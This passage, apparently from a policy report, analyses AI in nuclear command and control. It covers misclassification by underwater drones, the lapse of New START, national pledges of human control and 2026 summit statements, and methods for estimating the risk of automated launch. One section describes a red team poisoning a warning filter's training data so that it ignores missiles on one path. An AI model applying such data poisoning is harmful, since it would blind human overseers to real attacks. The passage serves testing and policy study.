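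If both sides let machines choose and attack conventional targets, a battle could also develop faster than commanders could follow. A government that feared losing before it understood what was happening might take the same steps as if it feared a disarming strike, such as automating part of its nuclear launch process. Horowitz and colleagues mention Russian strategists who thought robotic weapons might one day have battlefield effects comparable to those of nuclear weapons. A state that faced such weapons but had none of its own might threaten to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

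Weaker states might instead use the technology to catch up in conventional strength and rely less on their nuclear weapons, since much of it is commercial and spreads quickly. No nuclear powers have fought a war with large autonomous forces on both sides, so nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

### An encounter under water

In a hypothetical case, two nuclear states are fighting a conventional war at sea. One sends out uncrewed underwater vehicles to find the attack submarines that threaten its ships. It does not plan to hunt missile submarines, which carry the other side's second-strike capability.

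One vehicle detects a submarine and has to classify it. Suppose its software correctly identifies both types 90 per cent of the time, and nine in ten submarines in the area are attack submarines. When the software reports an attack submarine, the chance that it is really a missile submarine is:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ [(0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9)] ≈ 1.2 per cent

Closer to the enemy's home waters, half the submarines might carry nuclear missiles. The chance of a mistake would then rise to 10 per cent with the same software. A navy that tested the vehicle in the open ocean could badly underestimate the danger.

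The vehicle next needs permission to attack. Communication under water is slow and short-range, so it might have to surface or send its report through a relay. If a reply takes six hours and the submarine is moving at 8 knots, the submarine could be 48 nautical miles away when the reply arrives. The navy therefore has a strong incentive to let the vehicle attack without permission, or to treat silence from headquarters as consent. Under the second arrangement, a human is on the loop in name, but the report may not have reached anyone.

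Suppose instead that the vehicle only follows the submarine. The crew hear it but cannot tell whether it is armed. They can try to escape, destroy it or radio for instructions, though a transmission might give away their position. If they report it, their government learns that an enemy machine is tracking part of its nuclear deterrent. The enemy may truthfully say that its software made a mistake, but it has no quick way to prove this during a war.

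An actual sinking might be even harder to interpret. Missile submarines avoid transmitting on patrol, so a government might not learn of the loss for days, or might mistake a radio failure for a sinking. The main danger is that a frightened government would think a disarming strike had begun. One lost submarine would not amount to such a strike, since destroying a whole fleet is far harder.

### Would habits from the Iran war carry over?

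Military use of AI has expanded from sorting data to planning operations. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the Pentagon first used AI in Project Maven, which processed video from drones. Scharre and Depp reported that in the 2026 war with Iran, the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning, both of which feed into the choice of targets. This is good evidence that American forces are willing to rely on such tools in a real war, but it does not show that the tools were accurate or that a machine chose what to attack.

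Fast targeting can weaken human review even if every strike still needs approval. If ten officers each spend ten hours a day checking proposed targets, they have 12 minutes for each of 500 daily proposals. If better software produces 2,000 proposals a day, they have three minutes for each. Commanders could hire more reviewers or accept fewer targets, but in a war they will be under pressure to do neither. Officers may come to think of three-minute checks as normal.

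Some of these officers will later work on nuclear plans or brief people who do. They might trust the software as much as they did in conventional work, where mistakes were easier to detect. After a conventional strike, analysts can often check images of the site to see whether the target was what the software reported, but nuclear planners get no such feedback.

Nuclear staffs also have reasons to resist. They prepare many plans long in advance, certify core systems strictly, and answer to a president who alone can authorise nuclear use. Scharre and Depp find that nuclear uses of AI lag behind other military uses, which suggests that this resistance has held so far. No public evidence shows that targeting habits from Iran have spread to nuclear planning.

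These habits could matter sooner in a conventional war against a nuclear-armed opponent. Conventional officers would choose targets using the tools they knew from Iran, and one of the 2,000 entries on the day's list might be a command post that also passed on nuclear orders.

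## What restrains nuclear states as arms control erodes?

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and no binding limits have replaced it. Nuclear states now refrain from automating launch mainly because their leaders want to stay in control. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also endorsed, in some form, the principle that humans should control nuclear weapons. But outsiders cannot check whether they follow it, and only one of the main commitments, an American statement of policy, appears in a statute.

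The loss of treaties gives military planners more reason to want AI for warning and planning. No public evidence shows that this loss has led any state to automate a launch decision.

### What New START limited

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers including those not in use. Warheads in storage and shorter-range weapons did not count, so both countries could comply while keeping much larger stockpiles. *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026) estimates these at more than 5,000 warheads each.

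The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year. On up to ten of them, inspectors could visit a base with deployed weapons, choose a missile and count its warheads. Suppose a state had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles. If inspectors checked ten missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

After two years it would be 88 per cent. The two sides also exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status.

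Most of this checking stopped long before the treaty expired. Inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's limits on nuclear forces, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. The limits expired in February 2026, after almost six years without inspections.

Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's missile and warhead limits for another year, but President Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026). In May, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly criticised Washington for letting the treaty lapse. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, which has more than 600 warheads. The Pentagon projects that China will have 1,000 by the end of the decade, Ozimek (2026) reports in *Trump,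 Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. China objects that its arsenal is still far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

### From a lost treaty to more automation

Without inspections, planners have to estimate how many warheads the other side has deployed. The United States has about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, each carrying one warhead but able to carry three. Satellite images show the silos but not the number of warheads inside. A Russian planner who once relied on inspectors to confirm 400 warheads might now prepare for 1,200. The higher number would make an American disarming strike look more feasible, and fear of such a strike is the strongest motive for automating retaliation.

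The end of inspections is well documented, but the rest of this chain is inference. Neither government publishes its planners' assumptions, and intelligence agencies have other ways to estimate an opponent's forces.

Larger forces could also encourage automation by creating more work. If the United States has to plan for war with Russia, China or both at once, its staff will have more targets to track and more options to prepare, so software that does this quickly will look more useful. But General Cotton was already asking for such software in 2024, when the limits still applied, so their expiry cannot explain why Strategic Command wanted it.

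A larger arsenal also weakens the case for automatic launch, because more weapons are likely to survive an attack. If a disarming strike missed 5 per cent of China's warheads, for example, 30 would survive from an arsenal of 600 and 50 from an arsenal of 1,000. An arms race could therefore increase demand for AI in planning while reducing the need for automatic retaliation.

The end of New START also closed a channel of communication. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the treaty, according to the State Department. If a missile left its silo for maintenance, the other side's analysts knew why. Without that explanation, analysts or their software might mistake routine work for preparation for war. That mistake would raise the prior chance of an attack in the earlier calculation of how far to trust an alert, so the same alert would look more alarming.

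The arrangements that matter most for false alarms do not depend on New START. Under a separate 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia notify each other before launching long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so. The Moscow–Washington hotline dates from 1963. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster, says it was an encrypted telegraph link rather than a red telephone.

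The history of Perimeter gives reason to doubt that treaties prevent automation. While Soviet engineers were developing and testing it, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences, and the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated limits on missile launchers. Neither covered how launch orders were transmitted. New START did not cover command software either, and much of the current American work on nuclear AI began while that treaty was in force.

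No leader is known to have said that a lapsed treaty led him to automate a launch decision. There is better evidence that losing a treaty contributed to new kinds of delivery vehicle. When Putin presented Poseidon and Burevestnik in 2018, he described Russia's new weapons as a response to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and to the American missile defences that followed. However, Putin had an interest in blaming Washington, and Russia might have developed the weapons anyway.

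The ABM Treaty also banned defences covering a whole country, so it would have prohibited Golden Dome. Xi and Putin said in May that the plan threatened strategic stability. If a treaty could reduce the pressure to automate, one limiting missile defences might do more than one limiting only warheads, because it would address the fear that retaliation could fail.

### The promises of human control

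Governments have made promises about AI in conference papers, speeches and policy documents. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, has collected the wording in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Its table refers to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

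| Who and when | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political pledge in an NPT working paper |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement by two leaders |
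| US Congress, defence act for fiscal year 2025, Section 1638 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a statute |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Government white paper |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Diplomatic statement |
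| United States, May 2026 | "in all cases" a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | National report to the NPT conference |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | National report to the NPT conference |

These promises cover different parts of the process. Biden and Xi referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep that promise while software did everything up to the final choice. The American, British and French pledge goes further because "informing" a decision includes warning and intelligence, but it still does not rule out delegating the decision to software in practice.

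The American wording has also changed slightly. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all critical actions that inform or carry out the president's decision. In its 2026 report, it promised to keep one for informing and carrying out the decision but no longer mentioned all critical actions. A warning system in which one officer checked only the final result might satisfy the 2026 wording but violate the 2022 wording. The Arms Control Association regards the 2026 text as a reaffirmation, and officials may not have intended any difference.

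Section 1638 has the firmest legal status because Congress passed it and the president signed it. But its wording, "should not compromise", sets an aim without banning any particular system. Congress could also repeal or rewrite it, and it has no force outside the United States.

Russia's report leaves the most room for automation. People can play a "decisive role" in a system that automates nearly everything else, as the officers in Perimeter's bunker arguably did. In comments on a UN resolution of December 2024, Russia accepted human control as an important constraint on military AI and said that a human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force. It opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. This criticism is fair, but Russia has not defined a "decisive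 role" either.

China's white paper covers AI-enabled weapons in general and says that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility". The 2024 statement with Biden is therefore China's more specific commitment on nuclear use. CCTV News repeated the statement in October 2026, well after Biden left office, which suggests that Beijing still accepts it.

India's statement is a change, because its envoys to the United Nations had refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Saalman. Pakistan has told the UN that it supports human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse that principle, though this is a little weaker than a promise to follow it.

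The Arms Control Association lists no commitment from Israel or North Korea. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to control them in a particular way. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces suggests the opposite of such a promise, since it provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" may refer to standing orders for officers, and the law is not evidence of a machine that can launch. But North Korea also has one of the strongest motives to automate, so a commitment from it might matter most.

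AI can also cause trouble that none of these commitments cover. In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had prepared to intercept a merchant ship because an intelligence report wrongly described its cargo as nuclear material. According to CCTV News, which broadcast the CNN reporter's account, an officer checked the report just before the operation and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CCTV is a Chinese state broadcaster with an interest in publicising American mistakes, but the account comes from an American journalist. The human check worked, but only after the false report had set an operation in motion. Nobody was considering a nuclear strike, so a promise about nuclear decisions would not have applied.

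### Summits and talks on military AI

Governments have also tried to agree on rules for military AI as a whole. At a summit in South Korea in 2024, participating states drew up a *Blueprint for Action* that repeated the American, British and French wording on nuclear weapons. Those three countries and Pakistan endorsed it. At the next summit, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 states endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

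The low number is a sign of weaker support for common rules, but it does not show that Washington had abandoned its promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Washington repeated that promise to the NPT conference three months later. The Trump administration seems more willing to state its own policy than to join a broad agreement on military AI.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command. According to Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site, it calls for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems and prohibits AI from starting a strike on its own. The resolution is a recommendation and is not legally binding, but other governments can cite it when a nuclear state does not follow it.

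In separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, government experts have met in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their mandate is to draft elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. They work by consensus, so any participating state can block the result, including Russia, which objects to terms like "meaningful human control."

An agreement under the convention would cover conventional weapons, not how a president receives a nuclear warning, but it could reduce the danger of an accidental attack on nuclear forces. For example, a rule requiring a person to approve each target might stop an underwater drone from sinking a missile submarine that it had mistaken for an attack submarine.

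### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. Before the summit, Pravda.Ru cited a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were seeking an agreement on human control over nuclear use. Their joint text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Global Times, 2026), does not include one. Its four points cover the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, and none mentions AI.

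In the fourth point, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Ozimek reports that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries published versions that differ mainly in the order of the names. All three governments have therefore endorsed the same words, which is not true of the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly reached the same day.

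Ronald Reagan used the sentence about nuclear war in 1984, and he and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it in a joint statement in November 1985. Two years later, their governments signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles. The five NPT nuclear powers repeated the sentence in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Seven weeks later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and went on to make nuclear threats. The sentence has preceded both disarmament and a major war, so its return in 2026 is weak evidence of what will follow.

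The promised dialogue matters more, because China has long resisted formal nuclear discussions with the United States and Russia. But *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the declaration has no timetable and no commitment to reduce weapons. Putin acknowledged that its goals were not ambitious and said nobody would be forced to comply. Talks on nuclear risk could cover AI in command systems, but the leaders have not said that AI will be included.

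### The American account of a deal with China

The day after the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent referred to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term for it.

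This would cover nuclear launch without mentioning it, since a nuclear strike would surely count as a major military operation. It would also cover large conventional attacks, which the Biden–Xi statement did not. But a human who is "involved" might only be on the loop, and American nuclear policy requires a human in the loop.

The two governments did not put the agreement in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's official account supports only part of what Bessent described. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions or major operations, and neither does Xinhua's longer Chinese-language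 report.

Xi may have agreed to more than his officials published, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific military commitment. According to HuffPost Greece, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI, but when asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. That answer fits a loose understanding better than a negotiated agreement.

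TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the US and Chinese governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human participation is enough. Neither has explained how it would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

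The United States and China have made more practical progress on communication. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, a think tank, told CCTV News that he understood the channel was already working. If an American underwater drone started following a Chinese missile submarine because of a software error, US officials could use such a channel to explain the error, though China would still have to decide whether to believe them.

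Aalok Mehta, an AI specialist at CSIS, warned before the September summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how seriously each government took it. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) also reports that Trump had ruled out negotiating limits on AI development. A hotline for incidents is compatible with that position because it does not restrict what either country builds.

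### Why promises have spread while limits have lapsed

Promising human control is much easier for a government than accepting a treaty limit on warheads, which requires it to give up weapons it may want and let foreign inspectors onto its bases. A leader who promises human control only has to rule out a machine that could start a nuclear war without him, and he probably does not want such a machine anyway.

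The promises may also help governments deal with criticism. Governments submitted the 2022 pledge and the 2026 American and Russian reports to NPT conferences, where states without nuclear weapons press nuclear states to disarm. A government with no reductions to announce can at least report a responsible policy on AI. This explanation is inferred from the timing and the audience, since no official has given it as a reason.

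No state is known to have automated launch, but that may be because leaders want to keep control anyway, not because the promises work. Better evidence for the promises would be a military that wanted an automated system and gave it up because of its government's promise, but no such case is publicly known. Soviet leaders decided against full automation decades before anyone made these promises, which suggests that self-interest can be enough.

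The promises could still influence choices about software. An American officer who objected to a planning tool could cite Section 1638 or the 2026 report, and members of Congress could ask how the tool complied. A promise also gives leaders a reason not to make the automated threats that Schwartz and Horowitz studied. A leader who announced such a system would be openly breaking his government's word, although that might persuade an opponent that he was serious.

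So far the end of New START has not weakened the norm of human control, the shared expectation that states will keep people in charge of nuclear use. India made its statement in the month the treaty expired, and the United States restated its policy three months later. Both are evidence against the idea that when one kind of restraint collapses, the others quickly follow. But they show only what governments are willing to say, because there are still no agreed definitions of how AI may be used in nuclear operations.

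The norm could erode without any government renouncing it. As software took over more of warning and planning, officials could still say, correctly under the Biden–Xi wording, that a human made the decision. Open defiance might spread faster. If one state announced an automated launch system, its rivals could argue that they needed one too, much as Putin cited American missile defences to justify new weapons.

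Leaders have made these promises when keeping humans in control has few disadvantages for them. A government that feared a disarming strike would risk more by waiting for a human decision, and the end of inspections and limits makes that fear more likely. It could also automate in secret and avoid criticism until someone found out.

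## How do analysts assess the chance of a move to autonomy?

Nobody can calculate the chance that a nuclear state will let a machine launch its weapons, because no state is known to have done so and one that did might keep it secret. Horowitz thinks AI is so new to the nuclear field that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about its effect on strategic stability.

Analysts assess the chance of a move to autonomy indirectly, using history, expert opinion, scenarios, games, experiments and studies of particular functions. The results are useful evidence about motives and dangers, but they are not forecasts of autonomy, although people often read them that way.

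### Historical analogy

The simplest historical argument is that leaders have never fully automated launch, so they probably never will. The nine nuclear states have had their weapons for roughly 500 years between them. By the statistical rule used earlier for warning models, 500 years without a case means that the chance is probably below 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6 per cent a year for each state. For nine states over the next ten years, a yearly chance of 0.6 per cent would still give:

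1 − 0.994⁹⁰ ≈ 42 per cent

The record is therefore consistent with either a negligible risk or a large one. The calculation treats every state and year alike and assumes that no state has automated in secret. It also counts early decades when nobody had the necessary electronics, and leaving those out would raise the upper limit on the risk.

Analysts can learn more about motives from a single case than from the count of cases. But both sides of the debate can cite Perimeter, because Soviet leaders automated most of the path to launch and then stopped. One system isn't enough to show which of those choices would be repeated.

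In Horowitz's model, which draws on other technologies, people typically trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. His example of the second stage is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Research suggests that the delay in adopting these newer rifles hurt the Union army.

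If nuclear AI follows this sequence, the danger of handing too much to machines is greatest soon after armed forces start using them. But Horowitz calls the model notional and notes that some products, such as DVD players, never had a period of inflated expectations. Also, unlike an army that finds out in battle whether its rifles work, nuclear warning officers may never see the event their software exists to detect, so they could stay in the first or second stage indefinitely.

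### What experts think

Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey of 85 experts from around the world, most of whom believed that technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. The survey predates the current generation of AI. Onderco and Zutt combined the survey with interviews of 14 decision-makers in *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021), and concluded that emerging technologies raise nuclear risk and destabilise deterrence.

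The two researchers presented their findings in October 2020 at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). According to VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, they had asked respondents about cyber technologies, AI and hypersonic weapons. The vast majority called all three destabilising and ranked hypersonic weapons as the most disruptive. Respondents also doubted that any of the three could replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The researchers saw some benefits, since AI combined with remote sensing could help verify arms control agreements.

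VCDNP gives the number of experts as 427, not 85, and does not explain the figure. It may be the number the researchers invited, which would mean that about 20 per cent replied. A low response rate would skew the results if people worried about new technology were more likely to answer.

The survey is reasonable evidence of whether experts thought the risk was rising or falling, but much weaker evidence of how large they thought the change was, because people who expect a tiny increase or a catastrophe can both answer that risk is rising. The survey also did not measure the chance of autonomy. A hypersonic missile could cause inadvertent escalation even if people made every decision, for example if they mistook a conventional warhead for a nuclear one.

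Most of the respondents were Western. For *Assessing Challenges and Opportunities in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jaeck (2021) asked similar questions of experts from regions including South Asia, the Middle East, China and Latin America, and found views much like those in the West. However, her 11 experts also included some from the United States and Europe, and the group was too small to show how opinion differs between regions.

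In early 2026 APLN, a network of senior policy figures and scholars in the Asia-Pacific, surveyed its members. About 150 received the questions, and 46 gave valid answers.

| Technology | Negative or very negative effect | Very negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities against nuclear command | 91% | 52% |
| Hypersonic delivery | 91% | 15% |
| AI in military decision-making | 70% | 26% |

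The 26 per cent for AI represents only 12 people. APLN treats the results as an informed indication of elite opinion that does not statistically represent any wider group. The greater worry about cyberattacks also does not clearly make autonomy more or less likely. A government might refuse to automate for fear that hackers would hijack the system, or it might automate for fear that they would cut the leader's communications.

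The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has surveyed 111 national security professionals about advanced AI in general. In a foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), Shanahan and Philip Reiner report that most respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. They add that policy has kept nuclear launch decisions "walled off from AI" while AI enters warning and decision support. Their point about policy is an observation by two experienced people, and the respondents' catastrophe estimates do not show how long policy will keep AI out of launch decisions.

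### Are there any published odds?

None of these surveys gives a probability or a date for autonomous nuclear command. The closest published figure is for nuclear catastrophe from any cause. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5 per cent, or roughly 0.25 per cent a year over about 20 years. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave a significantly lower figure, and the public's estimate was about twice the experts'.

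The same experts estimated that nuclear states could cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 per cent if they systematically reviewed their risks of accidental launch. Superforecasters expected a 10 per cent reduction. If the reviews affected only accidental launches, the experts must attribute at least a fifth of the total risk to such accidents. But human error can also cause accidental launches, so we cannot infer from this estimate how much of the risk comes from automation.

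Forecasters would first need to define autonomy, and their definition could completely change their estimate of, for example, the chance that a nuclear state will automate launch by 2035. If the definition includes systems in which officers only confirm a checklist before a machine sends the order, Perimeter may have qualified in the 1980s. If the machine must detect the attack, choose the response and launch without anyone's approval, no known system qualifies. Neither definition would include de facto delegation, although a president who could not check the software's output might have no more real control than the officers in the Perimeter bunker.

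Someone would also have to determine later whether the forecast was right. Forecasters learn by comparing their estimates with events, and they could not do this if the system were secret.

### Scenarios, games and experiments

Analysts can use a scenario to show that a route to autonomy is possible and where someone might block it. They can also combine events that surveys treat separately, such as a cyberattack and a conventional war. In 2018, RAND researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn sorted expert views into three groups, which Jaeck summarises. Some experts thought nuclear war was too complex for AI to make much difference. Others feared that AI would expose a state's missiles, or that leaders would believe it had. A third group expected enemies to deceive the AI. Each view suggests a different scenario, but the classification does not show which is most likely.

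Detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. If a story needs five things to happen, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of:

0.7⁵ ≈ 17 per cent

Adding a sixth step might make the story more vivid but can only make it less likely. There may be many routes to autonomy, however, so a low probability for one story does not mean autonomy is unlikely.

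War games add players who react to one another. They can reveal choices that planners had not foreseen, but how often an outcome occurs depends on the game's rules, as the scoring in Payne's games showed. Most games would also begin too late to measure the chance of a move to autonomy. If players receive an automated system at the start, nobody has to decide whether to pay for it, certify it or trust the engineers. A game about those decisions would need ministers, generals and budget officials, and would cover years instead of days.

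Survey experiments are better at isolating a cause. Schwartz and Horowitz changed only how Russia would carry out its threat, so they could attribute differences in the answers to automation. To justify using ordinary citizens, they cite an analysis of 162 pairs of experiments, which found that elites and the public generally respond to such changes in the same way. But other studies they cite found large gaps between the two groups in basic support for nuclear use. An experiment on citizens may therefore correctly show the direction of an effect but poorly estimate how many officials hold a particular view.

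Their participants were also the ones being threatened. The results show that a state might gain from automating, but estimating how likely a state is to do so would require evidence about the leaders and officers who would have to give up control, and few of them are likely to take part in a published experiment.

### One warning tool assessed in three ways

Other analysts divide nuclear command into functions and judge the risk of AI in each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a meeting where 30 specialists did this. They saw little risk in maintenance and much more in planning, targeting and decision support. They thought AI was most useful where the stakes were low, real data were available and people could check the results.

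The specialists placed early warning among the low-stakes functions, while the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* places it among the high-stakes ones. The disagreement is partly about which technology is meant. The specialists had in mind the rule-based software that already merges warning data, and they became more worried when they considered generative AI, which produces new text or images, so "early warning" is too broad a category for a single rating.

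A more specific example is software that rejects false missile tracks, of the kind Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force. An analyst using the memo's framework would apply three tests to it.

1. Evaluators would look for confabulation, in which generative AI confidently presents something false. A track filter does not write text, so its nearest equivalent is a wrong classification. Evaluators would run it on realistic and possibly secret data, including sunlit clouds, space launches and readings from damaged sensors. If an LLM summarised the results for a commander, they would also compare its statements with the sensor records.
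2. Operators would use the filter in conditions close to real ones, including when they were tired, distracted or under pressure. Suppose it makes one mistake in every 1,000 tracks. If rested operators catch 80 per cent of its mistakes and exhausted ones catch 40 per cent, three times as many mistakes get past the exhausted operators. A test of the software alone would miss this.
3. A red team, which plays the part of an enemy, would attack the filter and watch how both the software and its operators behaved. It might corrupt the training data so that the filter ignored missiles on one unusual path. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not expose the trick, because they would contain no missiles on that path.

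The memo does not set a pass mark. It would have Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office apply the framework, but Strategic Command also wants AI tools and so has an interest in approving them. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology survey agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity for testing AI (Shanahan and Reiner, in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues).

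Su and colleagues at SIPRI examine early warning in terms of relations between states, using official statements, policy documents and scholarly work. They recognise that AI could give leaders more time, but they worry about false alarms and missed attacks. Fear of missing an attack could push a state to adopt AI faster and more widely.

SIPRI's approach covers a danger that the three tests would not detect. The filter might work so well that a government felt safe enough to adopt launch on warning, and a rival might respond by raising its alert level. Every component would have passed its tests, but both states would have less time to correct a mistake. However, the approach cannot establish whether a particular filter works.

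A third way is to weigh harms against benefits, as Herbert Lin proposed in the *Texas National Security Review* in June 2025. To illustrate with numbers that are not Lin's, suppose the filter reduces the yearly chance that a serious false alarm reaches the president from 2 to 1 per cent, but raises the share of real attacks that the system misses from 1 to 2 per cent. Suppose also that the yearly chance of an attack is 0.5 per cent.

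The extra missed attacks would come to 0.5% × 1%, or one in 20,000 years. The benefit depends on how often a president would launch in response to a false alarm:

- At one false alarm in 100, the filter prevents a mistaken launch once in 10,000 years, so the benefit is twice as frequent as the cost.
- At one in 500, it prevents one in 50,000 years, and the cost is more frequent than the benefit.

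Nobody knows which figure is more accurate. False alarms and missed warnings also have different consequences. A state with a secure second-strike capability can still retaliate after a missed warning, so it should give more weight to preventing false alarms.

The specialists at the federation's meeting also wanted AI compared with other ways of getting the same benefit. They noted that leaders can also gain time by changing doctrine or making simpler technical upgrades. If another radar would prevent as many false alarms without missing more attacks, the AI filter would be hard to justify even if it passed every test.

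These assessments can help a government decide whether to install a tool, but they do not estimate where a series of such decisions will lead. A state could approve a track filter, a threat estimator and an option ranker separately, each for good reasons, and as a result its president could see almost exclusively what software has selected.

### How the three drivers combine

Any estimate of autonomy has to deal with how its possible causes combine. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance over the next decade of each of three things: a severe breakdown in relations between the great powers, AI that militaries consider good enough for nuclear decisions, and the loss of most remaining arms control. If the three are independent, the chance of all of them is:

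0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent

If they always occur together, the chance is 50 per cent, four times as high, although the chance of each driver has not changed.

| Outcome | If independent | If they always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.5% | 50% |
| At least one | 87.5% | 50% |
| None | 12.5% | 50% |

The actual chance probably lies between these extremes, because the drivers affect one another. Hostile governments find it harder to negotiate and have more reason to spend money on military AI. The loss of inspections, or AI that seemed able to find hidden missiles, could also make relations worse. Suppose the chance of a breakdown in relations was 50 per cent, a breakdown raised the chance of losing arms control to 80 per cent, and those two events together raised the chance of sufficiently trusted AI to 90 per cent. The chance of all three would then be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9,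 or 36 per cent.

Danger can also lead governments to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up the Moscow–Washington hotline the year after the Cuban missile crisis. A frightening accident with military AI might likewise lead to an agreement, in which case more capable AI would strengthen arms control.

A state could automate without all three drivers being present. Soviet engineers developed Perimeter without modern AI, while arms control treaties were in force. A government that expected a disarming strike might do the same today. A government in a fairly calm period might instead come to rely so heavily on very good software that its leaders could no longer question it.

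If any one driver is enough for a move to autonomy, links between the drivers make the move less likely. In the example, they reduce the chance that at least one driver occurs from 87.5 per cent to 50 per cent. An analyst therefore has to know whether the move requires all three drivers before saying whether links between them make it more likely.

These figures also do not measure the chance of autonomy itself. If a state automated launch in one of every 20 decades in which all three drivers were present, the chance of autonomy by that route would be 0.6 per cent for independent drivers and 2.5 per cent for drivers that always occurred together. The one-in-20 rate is invented, and no historical record exists to estimate it from.

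### Signs that a state is moving towards autonomy

Since long-range forecasts are so uncertain, analysts can also watch for changes in what states do. Most of the visible signs have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Why it might matter | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine that allows launch on warning data, or drops a promise of human control | Leaders may be preparing for faster responses | The government may only want to deter an enemy; wording such as North Korea's "automatically" may refer to orders for officers |
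| Pre-delegation of launch authority | The state fears losing its leaders or communications | Giving officers more authority may be a substitute for automation |
| Shorter decision procedures | People have less time to question a machine | Faster staff work may leave the leader more time to think |
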